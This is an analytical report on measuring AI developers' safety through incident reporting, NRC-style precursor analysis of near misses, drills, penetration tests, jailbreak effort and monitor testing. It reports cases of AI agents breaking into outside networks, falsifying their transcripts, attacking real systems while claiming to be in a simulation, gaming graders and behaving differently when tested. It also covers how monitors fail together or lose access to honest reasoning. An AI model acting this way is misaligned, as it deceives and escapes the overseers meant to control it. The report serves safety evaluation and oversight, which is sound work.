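In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's RAISE Act will add another in January 2027. The rules in California, the EU and New York mostly concern serious harm, so they would leave many near misses out of the record.

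| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Near misses without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only certain cases of deception by a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Generally not covered |
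| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same as California |

SB 53 requires reports of four types of "critical safety incidents". Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth type is reportable even without harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

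The attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain that boundary is. Nobody was injured, so a duty to report would probably depend on the deception clause. The agents falsified some of their transcripts during a hacking test that was not designed to produce deception, but lawyers could disagree about whether small falsifications demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause seems unlikely to cover Anthropic's incidents, because its models did not try to hide what they had done.

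The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and the EU Code is a voluntary way to meet that duty. The deadline is 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The five-day rule could apply to a break-in that injures nobody. It's less clear whether the rule would apply to a model used only inside a company, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market.

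New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule that covered events showing an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of controls. The final law follows California's definitions more closely, which simplifies compliance for companies but leaves out many of the events a rater would want to count.

Even mandatory reports may be of limited use to a rater. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. A rater who wants details of near misses will have to get them by agreement, for instance where an insurer makes reporting a condition of cover.

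### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public, many of them based on news stories. MIT's tracker uses language models to classify the entries by type of harm, cause and severity. This makes thousands of stories easier to search, but it can't add cases that nobody reported or details that the reports leave out.

Wei and Heim find that public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that companies and governments contribute little to them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim studied have some reporting system besides independent databases. A public database for dams has much better coverage because it draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

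Small errors in dates can distort measurements. The AI Incident Database lists 26 July as the start of the AISI incident, but AISI gives 25 July. Using the database's date would reduce the time to detection from three days to two.

Entries also become outdated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September, describes three affected organisations and attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic later disclosed the incident from January and emphasised the models' own reasoning more. The entry is also dated a month after the 30 July disclosure, so plotting incidents by entry date would put them in the wrong month.

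MIT's researchers tested how well language models classify incidents by comparing the models' answers with those two human reviewers had agreed on. On severity, several models matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the humans, but that level was only 0.31. On risk levels under the EU AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Clearer instructions brought Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to the human level, but the researchers developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. Opus was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time when it repeated a classification.

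Companies' own publications have similar limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of people who tried to use Claude for crime, surveillance and other harmful purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. Because the cases were selected, they help readers learn what attackers try but can't be used to calculate how often attackers succeed.

Public databases help raters find cases and notice events that a developer left out of its own report. The number of entries shouldn't affect a developer's score, because a higher count may only mean that journalists paid more attention to the company.

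### Confidential reporting in aviation

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has let pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes that nobody would otherwise report. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA runs the system. NASA removes the reporter's name and other identifying details, then shares the safety lessons.

Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" for voluntary systems and say people trust it partly because NASA, which runs it, has no power to punish them. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

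A similar system for AI could encourage engineers to report problems that their managers had not recognised as serious. In May, for example, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents getting online. A confidential report to an outside body might have prompted questions about this before July, but only if that body had the expertise to see why the behaviour mattered and a way to warn the company quickly.

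Anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots but only about nine leading AI developers, and their systems are distinctive. Removing the company's name from a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would not have hidden its identity. The body receiving the reports might have to combine several cases before publishing, which would delay the lessons.

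Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System can't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to file them. If a rater lowered an AI developer's score because of similar reports, the developer's staff would have a reason to stop filing them.

Wei and Heim find that few systems succeed at both promoting learning and holding companies responsible, because the two aims require different rules. AI developers probably need both a confidential reporting channel that has no effect on their scores and a mandatory log of serious events that auditors can check. The rater could use the log for counts and rates, and ask only whether staff know about the confidential channel and are free to use it.

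## Weighing near misses by how close they came to catastrophe

Severity grades depend on what happened, so an attack that failed by luck gets a low grade. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) corrects for luck by estimating, for each serious event at a power plant, the probability that it would have ended in damage to the reactor core. A near miss with such an estimate is called a precursor. Raters of AI developers could do the same calculation, but they would have to guess some of the numbers that nuclear engineers can look up.

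### How NRC analyses an event

In 1978, the reviewers of an early study of reactor safety recommended that NRC analyse possible precursors as they appeared. The accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core, followed in 1979, and NRC then set up its precursor programme. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the process:

1. Plants have to report certain failures and shutdowns. A national laboratory compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. One criterion covers anything else that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria and go no further.
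2. An analyst checks whether a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions can rule the event out.
3. If it can't, the analyst takes NRC's computer model of that particular plant and enters the failures that occurred. Safeguards that worked on the day keep their usual chance of failing, since the plant may not be so fortunate next time. The analyst also considers whether staff could have repaired the equipment or managed without it.
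4. The model gives the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the probability given what had already gone wrong.
5. A second analyst and a manager check the result, and the plant has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage was at least 1 in a million, as important from 1 in 10,000 and as significant from 1 in 1,000. The precursor threshold can be higher for events that begin with a reactor shutdown, because NRC wants to leave out routine shutdowns. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes an event at the Waterford plant in which a transformer caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event did not count as a precursor.

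Many precursors involve broken equipment that nobody needed at the time. For these, NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it had been unusable since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the analyst has to treat those days separately because the plant had no working emergency generator. The risk also depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar closed the wrong valve while half of a cooling system was under maintenance, which disabled the other half. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and NRC rated the risk as very low.

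In 2024, the NRC received 165 reports. Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Eight of those produced nine precursors, because one report concerned a generator that served two reactors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at a plant that had not reported the fault.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026) came out on the same day in June 2026. The second reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence in the year to September 2025. A significant precursor would have met those criteria, so there were none that year.

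The last significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, with a probability of 6 in 1,000. Analysts combined several faults that the plant had discovered on different dates, including damage to the reactor vessel's lid and a drain that might have clogged when the emergency cooling system needed it. The Shearon Harris plant had the same probability in 1991, although nothing dramatic had happened there. Valves and pipes that had been faulty for a whole refuelling cycle would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor.

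Such faults can last much longer. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 90 precursors from the previous decade that involved faulty equipment, and 26% of those faults had existed for at least ten years. A log of AI incidents that lists only what agents did would miss similar faults, such as a monitor that had stopped working months earlier.

The probabilities also change which events deserve attention. NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, less than 3% of the count, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. NRC also infers that its oversight is working because precursors showed no statistically significant increase. That inference seems too confident for the most serious precursors, because only two important precursors occurred in ten years and their rate could double without a statistical test detecting it.

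### An AI agent in someone else's network

The same method works for an AI event, as in this example with invented numbers. During a test, an agent breaks into an outside company's network. The break-in has already happened, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate its probability. Two monitors could still stop the agent. One reviews its actions and fails 30% of the time, and the other watches network traffic and fails 20% of the time. If both fail, the probability that this kind of access allows the agent to cause a catastrophe is 0.001.

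If the monitors fail independently, the conditional probability of catastrophe is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000.

By the NRC's thresholds, the event would be a precursor but not an important one. It would get the same figure whether the first monitor caught the agent within seconds or the second caught it just in time, because the figure depends on how much protection remained when the agent broke in. A rater may still want to record which of these happened.

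A broken monitor can be a precursor even if no agent takes advantage of it. Suppose agents break into outside systems about once every 100 days, and the first monitor is down for 40 days. During that time, a break-in has to get past only the second monitor, so its chance of ending in catastrophe rises from 6 to 20 in 100,000. The developer should expect 0.4 break-ins in 40 days, so the outage adds 0.4 × 14, or 5.6 in 100,000, to the chance of catastrophe. That is almost as much as a break-in adds with both monitors working, so a rater should count the outage even if no break-in happened during it.

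### When one fault disables both monitors

The figure of 6 in 100,000 is too low if the monitors can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one shared cause disables both. In the other 90% of cases, they fail independently as before:

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.000154, or about 15 in 100,000.

The event is now above the NRC's threshold for an important precursor. Nearly two thirds of the risk comes from the shared cause, although that cause is less likely than either monitor failing on its own.

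Shared causes also change which improvements are worth making. The table gives the chance of catastrophe per 100,000 such events, assuming the shared cause would also disable a third monitor.

| Change | Monitors independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 15.4 |
| Second monitor fails half as often | 3 | 12.7 |
| Third monitor added, which fails 20% of the time | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| Chance of the shared cause falls from 10% to 5% | – | 10.7 |

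A third monitor reduces the risk by 80% if it is independent but by only 28% if the shared cause affects it too. As long as the shared cause affects every monitor, adding more can't bring the risk below 10 in 100,000. A rating that gives a point for each monitor would therefore reward developers for adding monitors rather than for dealing with the shared cause.

AI monitors can easily fail for the same reason. They may run on the same model, depend on the same logs or stop working after the same software update. A false statement in an agent's written reasoning could mislead any monitor that reads it, as happened with Anthropic's when a model wrote that it was in a simulation. The agent itself may also be a shared cause, because one that can hide from the first monitor can probably hide from the second. Reactor equipment can fail from shared causes too, but an agent, unlike a fault in a generator,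 may deliberately try to defeat each safeguard.

One way to look for shared causes is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If the same fault appears under both monitors, they aren't independent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites an early attempt to build such trees for AI incidents, in which language models suggested possible causes from incident reports. But public reports often lack the detail this requires, and a developer's engineers could probably draw a better tree from the system's design.

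The rater also has to know whether the failure rates of 30% and 20% come from tests in which the shared cause sometimes occurred. The figure of 15 in 100,000 assumes that they apply only when the shared cause is absent. If the tests did include it, the calculation counts it twice. The rates without it would be about 22% and 11%, and the result would be 12 in 100,000. A rater who knows only the overall rates can still calculate a maximum. The two monitors can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so the figure can't exceed 0.2 × 0.001, or 20 in 100,000.

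*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which treats safeguards as slices with holes that occasionally line up by chance. It argues that failures depend on how the system is built, and that removing a hazard is better than adding controls. In the example, that would mean giving the agent no route to outside networks. But developers can be wrong about whether a route exists, as several found in 2026, so they would still need some monitoring.

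### What AI risk models lack

The NRC has a model of each plant and long experience of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. It also relies on judgement where data are scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the NRC successfully uses structured expert estimates, and argues that early risk models for AI will have to depend on them heavily.

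Even NRC can't check its final figures against outcomes. The probabilities of the seven significant precursors from June 1985 to 2002 add up to only 0.031, so there was about a 97% chance that none of them would end in core damage. If NRC had underestimated every one by a factor of ten, the chance would still have been 73%. So the absence of core damage is hardly any evidence that the estimates are right. NRC can check the individual parts of the calculation, however, because plants regularly test their emergency equipment and record the failures.

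AI developers could test some of the parts too, particularly their monitors, but the rest are harder to test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and reviews the available methods. It explains that traditional risk assessment requires engineers to identify most ways a system can fail, which is difficult for general-purpose AI. Near misses are poorly documented, and a loss of control over an AI system has no historical equivalent. Most risk models also represent safeguards at one moment, while attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. A developer would have to revise its risk model whenever it replaced a monitor or gave its agents new permissions, which could be every few weeks.

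*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most developed method. It multiplies how often something starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the resulting harm. For a cyberattack, this means estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The risk without AI is estimated first, then how much AI adds. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity and revise their answers through a structured process. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

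In a precursor analysis, the analyst only has to estimate the probability of the remaining steps, because the sequence has already started and the harm is a catastrophe by definition. This removes some of the guesswork from a risk model, so near misses are worth collecting even when the final figure is uncertain.

Qualified estimators are hard to find because few people understand both AI and, say, attacks on power grids. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks, using a panel of cybersecurity experts for one scenario and experimenting with language models as estimators to cover more scenarios. Jackson and colleagues see promise in using language models this way but warn that it is circular to use AI systems to judge the risks of AI systems. The objection is especially strong for precursors, where a model might have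 to estimate how close a copy of itself came to causing a catastrophe.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that human experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely publicised failure, and anyone asked about escaping agents in August 2026 would surely have thought of Hugging Face. Large surveys could dilute individual mistakes but not a bias that most experts share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years, and 214 completed all three rounds. Such answers can help an analyst choose a starting point, but they don't show how close a particular event came to catastrophe.

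Jackson and colleagues find that most current models also treat their quantities as independent, although this is rarely justified. In their example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling every such link quickly becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

In the invented example, suppose experts put the chance of a shared cause between 2 and 30%, and the chance that access leads to catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The result then ranges from 8 in a million, which is barely a precursor, to 3 in 1,000, which is significant. Uncertainty about whether access leads to catastrophe changes the result by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of about four for uncertainty about the shared cause.

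Raters should therefore publish the two parts separately. The first is the probability that all remaining controls would have failed (15.4% in the example), an estimate that tests can improve. The second is the probability that uncontrolled access leads to catastrophe, which is mostly a guess but cancels out when a rater compares two events involving the same kind of access. If all controls would have failed with probability 15.4% at one developer and 3% at another, the first event was about five times as dangerous, whether uncontrolled access leads to catastrophe with probability 0.01 or 0.0001. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models in general, which can give different estimates of the damage but the same answer about which safeguard would help most.

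The evidence supports little more precision in the combined figure than a range spanning a factor of ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes broad bands for this reason, along with a written record of the assumptions behind each estimate. The NRC similarly sorts inspection findings into four colours, with boundaries that differ by factors of ten. An insurer could reasonably treat an event in the highest band differently from one in the lowest, but it shouldn't set different premiums for estimates of 12 and 15 in 100,000.

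### Do small events share causes with large ones?

H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers have drawn this ratio as a triangle ever since, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would also reduce deaths. If that were true of AI, raters could count minor incidents and skip the difficult estimates of how close each near miss came to catastrophe.

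As with the pyramid of refinery events, the conclusion depends on whether small and large accidents have the same causes, which the shape alone doesn't show. If a worker drops a hammer from a scaffold, it may miss everyone, bruise someone or kill someone. The difference is mostly luck, so a company that stops workers from dropping hammers will prevent deaths. But this won't prevent gas explosions, which have different causes.

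AI incidents include both kinds. A developer that halves the number of users who get a chatbot to break its content rules hasn't made its agents safer, just as BP's low injury rate at Texas City did not prevent an explosion.

Defenders of the triangle can reply that different accidents often have the same organisational causes. A company that ignores alerts about one kind of failure may well ignore alerts about others. NRC's data give this some support. When NRC reviewed precursors linked to inspection findings, it found that the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems, which could affect almost any equipment. The surveys of safety culture at nuclear plants also give some support, though the correlations were modest.

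Both sides may be partly right. Poor management probably raises the risk of many kinds of accident, but by different amounts, which a count of minor incidents can't show. A rater could treat many unrelated minor failures as weak evidence about management while basing most of the score on events of the relevant type.

Matching events by hazard type answers much of the objection. At a refinery, it is more useful to compare explosions with small leaks than with falls. The NRC's method requires this matching because an analyst has to trace a path from the event to core damage, and a worker's broken arm isn't on any such path. An AI rater could likewise list the kinds of events that lie on a path to catastrophe.

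| Route to catastrophe | Matching near miss | Why it might go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes control of critical systems | An agent enters an outside system without permission | The agent hides its actions or alters its records |
| A thief steals a model's weights and misuses them | Someone gains access to the weights, or an unexplained transfer of data begins | The theft leaves no trace |
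| A user gets help with a biological weapon | A user gets past the filters on dangerous biology | The request looks like ordinary research |

Events in the same row can have different causes. One agent may enter an outside system because somebody left a connection open, while another plans its escape and covers its tracks. Both belong in the first row, but closing the connection would stop only the first. A developer that fixes the simple cases will have fewer events in that row, but those that remain may be the more dangerous ones. Raters should therefore look at the causes of the events in each row before treating a falling count as an improvement.

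### Catastrophes without visible precursors

Some AI catastrophes might happen without any near miss that a rater could have recorded. The most discussed possibility is a model that behaves well for as long as people can stop it. Its record would look like a safe model's, so raters couldn't use the absence of near misses to tell the two apart. Such a model might still make mistakes, and the agents that falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026 show that some attempts at concealment are visible. But a more capable model would probably leave fewer clues.

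A stolen model could also cause harm with little or no warning, because the developer can't monitor it once the thief runs it on other computers. Similarly, someone who used a model to plan a biological attack would do most of the work in a laboratory, where no developer could observe it. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. However, that limit applies only to the models people had in those years.

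More generally, a near miss's estimated risk can become outdated when a developer releases a new model. Suppose an attack requires ten steps and the current model can complete eight. Its attempts fail, so analysts give them a very low probability of catastrophe, but the next model may be able to complete all ten. The NRC doesn't face this problem because reactors don't become much more capable between inspections. After each release, raters should recalculate the probabilities for earlier precursors as if the new model had been involved, which could turn an old minor event into an important one.

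Some harms build up gradually and have no single moment at which a control fails. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method applies to diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, and precursor analysis has the same limit. For these harms, and for the hidden ones, a rater should record "no evidence" instead of "no near misses", which readers would probably take as reassurance.

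## Testing controls directly as leading indicators

A rater can learn whether a control works before a near miss occurs, because testers can stage the event the control should stop. Testers also know how many events they staged and when each one began, which incident records often leave unclear. The main weakness of these tests is that a control can pass them and still fail in real use.

### How many passes are enough

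Suppose testers stage 20 violations and a monitor catches all of them. By the same formula as for quiet developer-years, a monitor that misses 13.9% of violations would have a 5% chance of catching all 20, since 0.861²⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, a perfect record in 20 trials is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%, or about one violation in seven.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Trials needed if all pass | Trials needed if one fails |
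|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers hold only if testers choose the number of trials in advance and report every result. If a company repairs the monitor after finding a failure, the repaired version is a new monitor, so the company can't simply add the old passes to the new ones.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose, in a made-up example, that testers reach 300 trials by repeating each of ten scenarios 30 times. A monitor that handles a scenario once will probably handle it again, so the repeats add little information. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per scenario and *r* is the correlation between results within a scenario. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300 / 15.5,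 or about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound is back at 14%. Sixty scenarios with five trials each would be equivalent to 100 independent trials, giving a bound of 3%.

A rater cannot estimate *r* from a perfect record, because every scenario had the same result. The rater has to assume a value, and should always ask for the number of scenarios as well as the number of trials.

### Incident drills

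In an unannounced drill, a tester sets off a harmless imitation of an incident, such as an agent contacting an outside server, without telling the staff on duty. The tester records when the alert went off, when a person read it, when someone decided to act and when the activity stopped. A few managers know about the drill so that they can keep it from disrupting customers.

A fast response in a drill is evidence that the people on duty could contain that kind of incident at that hour. It takes many drills to show that a team responds reliably, because a team that meets a one-hour target in eight out of eight drills could still miss it up to 31% of the time. Drills are probably most useful for the specific faults they expose, such as an alert that goes to someone who has left the company.

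A drill that starts with an alert doesn't test detection. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert in July 2026, and Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Both would have done well in a drill timed from alert to containment, even though neither noticed its incidents when they began. Some drills should therefore start with the staged event, which also gives the rater data for the planted-fault correction.

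Drills tend to use obvious incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and decided they didn't need to stop the test, so the problem was their judgement, not their speed. A rater can test judgement by including ambiguous signs in some drills and false alarms in others. Without the false alarms, a team could do well by shutting everything down at every alert.

### Penetration tests

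In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its systems. The contract should name a goal, such as copying a file that stands in for the model weights, and set a budget, a time limit and a starting point. The rater can then record whether the testers reached the goal, how long they went unnoticed, and how many of their routes still worked after the company made repairs.

If a skilled team spends six weeks trying to breach a developer's controls and fails, that is good evidence that the controls would stop attackers with similar skills and time. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop a state agency that can spend two years on the attack, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. A commercial test can therefore support a claim to meet RAND's SL3 better than a claim to meet SL4 or SL5. Test contracts also commonly exclude some methods, such as deceiving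 staff, and the rater should list these exclusions beside the result.

Testers who start from outside may use all their time on the outer defences and never reach the network that holds the weights. If they start with an ordinary employee's account, they test the inner defences, which would also have to stop a dishonest employee or an AI agent working inside the company.

After the break-ins of 2026, it seems sensible to ask for a further test in which the developer's best model attacks its sandbox, because human testers may miss weaknesses that hundreds of cooperating agents would find.

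Outside testers can be attacked too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Effort needed to defeat misuse safeguards

Misuse safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many harmful requests. Computer Weekly reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart.

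In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's experts needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This more recent figure doesn't extend the earlier trend, because the difficulty depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from AISI's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), describes a model that took about five hours to defeat on a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A rater therefore needs a separate figure for each subject.

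If a team takes a long time to get through, that is evidence that casual users won't. But six hours is how long one team took, and a better team might have been faster. The figure also doesn't show whether the developer would have noticed the attempts and closed the account, or whether the answers would have helped a real attacker.

Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs computing power more than expertise. Raters should record the cost of an attack and the number of requests as well as the hours. They should also repeat the measurement when attack methods improve, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

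### Repeating a developer's evaluations

Outsiders can find errors and selective reporting by rerunning the developer's own test. They can also check the developer's method by designing a different test of the same property.

METR came close to exactly repeating one of Anthropic's calculations. In the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic reported that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Using Anthropic's index of benchmarks, METR obtained 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed its higher figure to data from unreleased models. The similar results suggest that Anthropic calculated its number properly, but they don't validate the index, since both calculations used it. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate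 real progress.

Evaluators can agree on a result and still draw different conclusions from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rater should therefore ask outside evaluators both whether they got the same result and what they would conclude from it.

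In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models at least as well aligned as its own but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially on misuse. Competitors have the expertise for this and little reason to flatter each other. However, each company knew the other was writing a report about it, which may have made both more polite.

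Even a test result that has been successfully repeated may not apply in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University adds that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

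### Asking the staff

A confidential staff survey like the one at nuclear plants should probably ask mainly about events: whether the person saw a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, and what happened next. Questions about attitudes are less useful when almost everyone gives the same answer, as happened with some questions in the nuclear survey.

A good survey result suggests that known problems reach managers, but it can't reveal problems that nobody noticed. It can also be misleading if employees who fear retaliation don't reply. Suppose 120 of 200 employees answer and 12 of them say they fear retaliation. The share of all employees who fear it could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 80 do, to 46%, if all of them do. Raters should therefore publish the response rate.

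OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 shows how such fear can arise. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that one of the two said former colleagues were afraid to speak, and that OpenAI disputes this account. Employees might have left many questions unanswered in a survey that month, whichever side is right.

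Employees are also less reliable judges of things they can't observe directly. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Models that behave differently in tests

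A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of testing and oversight affects their behaviour. Other joint work found that as reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked.

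Fewer trials are useful when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, recognises 80% of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 60 tests are informative about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 5% instead of 1%. The tester may not know which 60 they are, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

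Testers can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested by building the test from records of real work. They can also check whether the model behaves much better in tests it appears to recognise than in the rest. If it does, the rater should discount its passes in the tests it appears to recognise. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation.

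Many monitors have a related problem because they read a model's reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through a task before acting. Traces may become less informative if training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, or if models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor's old test results would then overstate the protection it gives, even though nobody had changed it.

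A rater can check for this by testing the monitor with and without the traces. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 staged violations when it can read the traces and 50 when it sees only the model's actions. If those figures are 60 and 50 for the next model, the traces have lost most of their value as a warning.

The public usually sees at most summaries of a model's traces, but developers can share the raw traces with evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces.

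### Tests of a different version

Outside teams have long had to test versions of a model other than the final one. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes GPT-4's outside testers, who wrote that they could not reliably judge its dangers without testing the final version and training it further themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes giving outside teams early versions of later models.

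The safeguards in a test can differ from those in public use even if the model is the same. Anthropic ran its 2026 hacking evaluations without the filters and monitoring that protect its public models, and both companies relaxed some outer safeguards for their joint exercise in 2025. Such tests can show what a model is able or inclined to do, but not whether the missing safeguards work.

Testing only the final version is not enough, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

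Raters should therefore include the active safeguards and the model's permissions in the configuration they record with each result. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, while matters that change more slowly, such as governance, could wait for the next periodic review.

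### Safety scores that measure capability

A model can also do better on a safety test because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used ordinary benchmarks to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on several safety benchmarks, including one for truthful answers, correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present a gain in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to.

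Such a benchmark can still be useful, because users benefit when a more capable model makes fewer false statements, whatever the reason. But it gives an insurer little information about how careful the developer is. To separate the developer's care from the model's capability, a rater could compare the model with others of similar capability. In a hypothetical case where those models average 80 on a safety test and the developer's model scores 84, only the extra 4 points might reflect the developer's own safety work.

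This objection seems to apply less to the effort needed to defeat misuse safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. With enough access, they could measure several things that outsiders can't:

- the share of the company's internal AI agents that its monitors cover;
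- the time that alerts wait before a person reads them;
- changes in a model's behaviour during training;
- the difference between written procedures and what staff describe in private.

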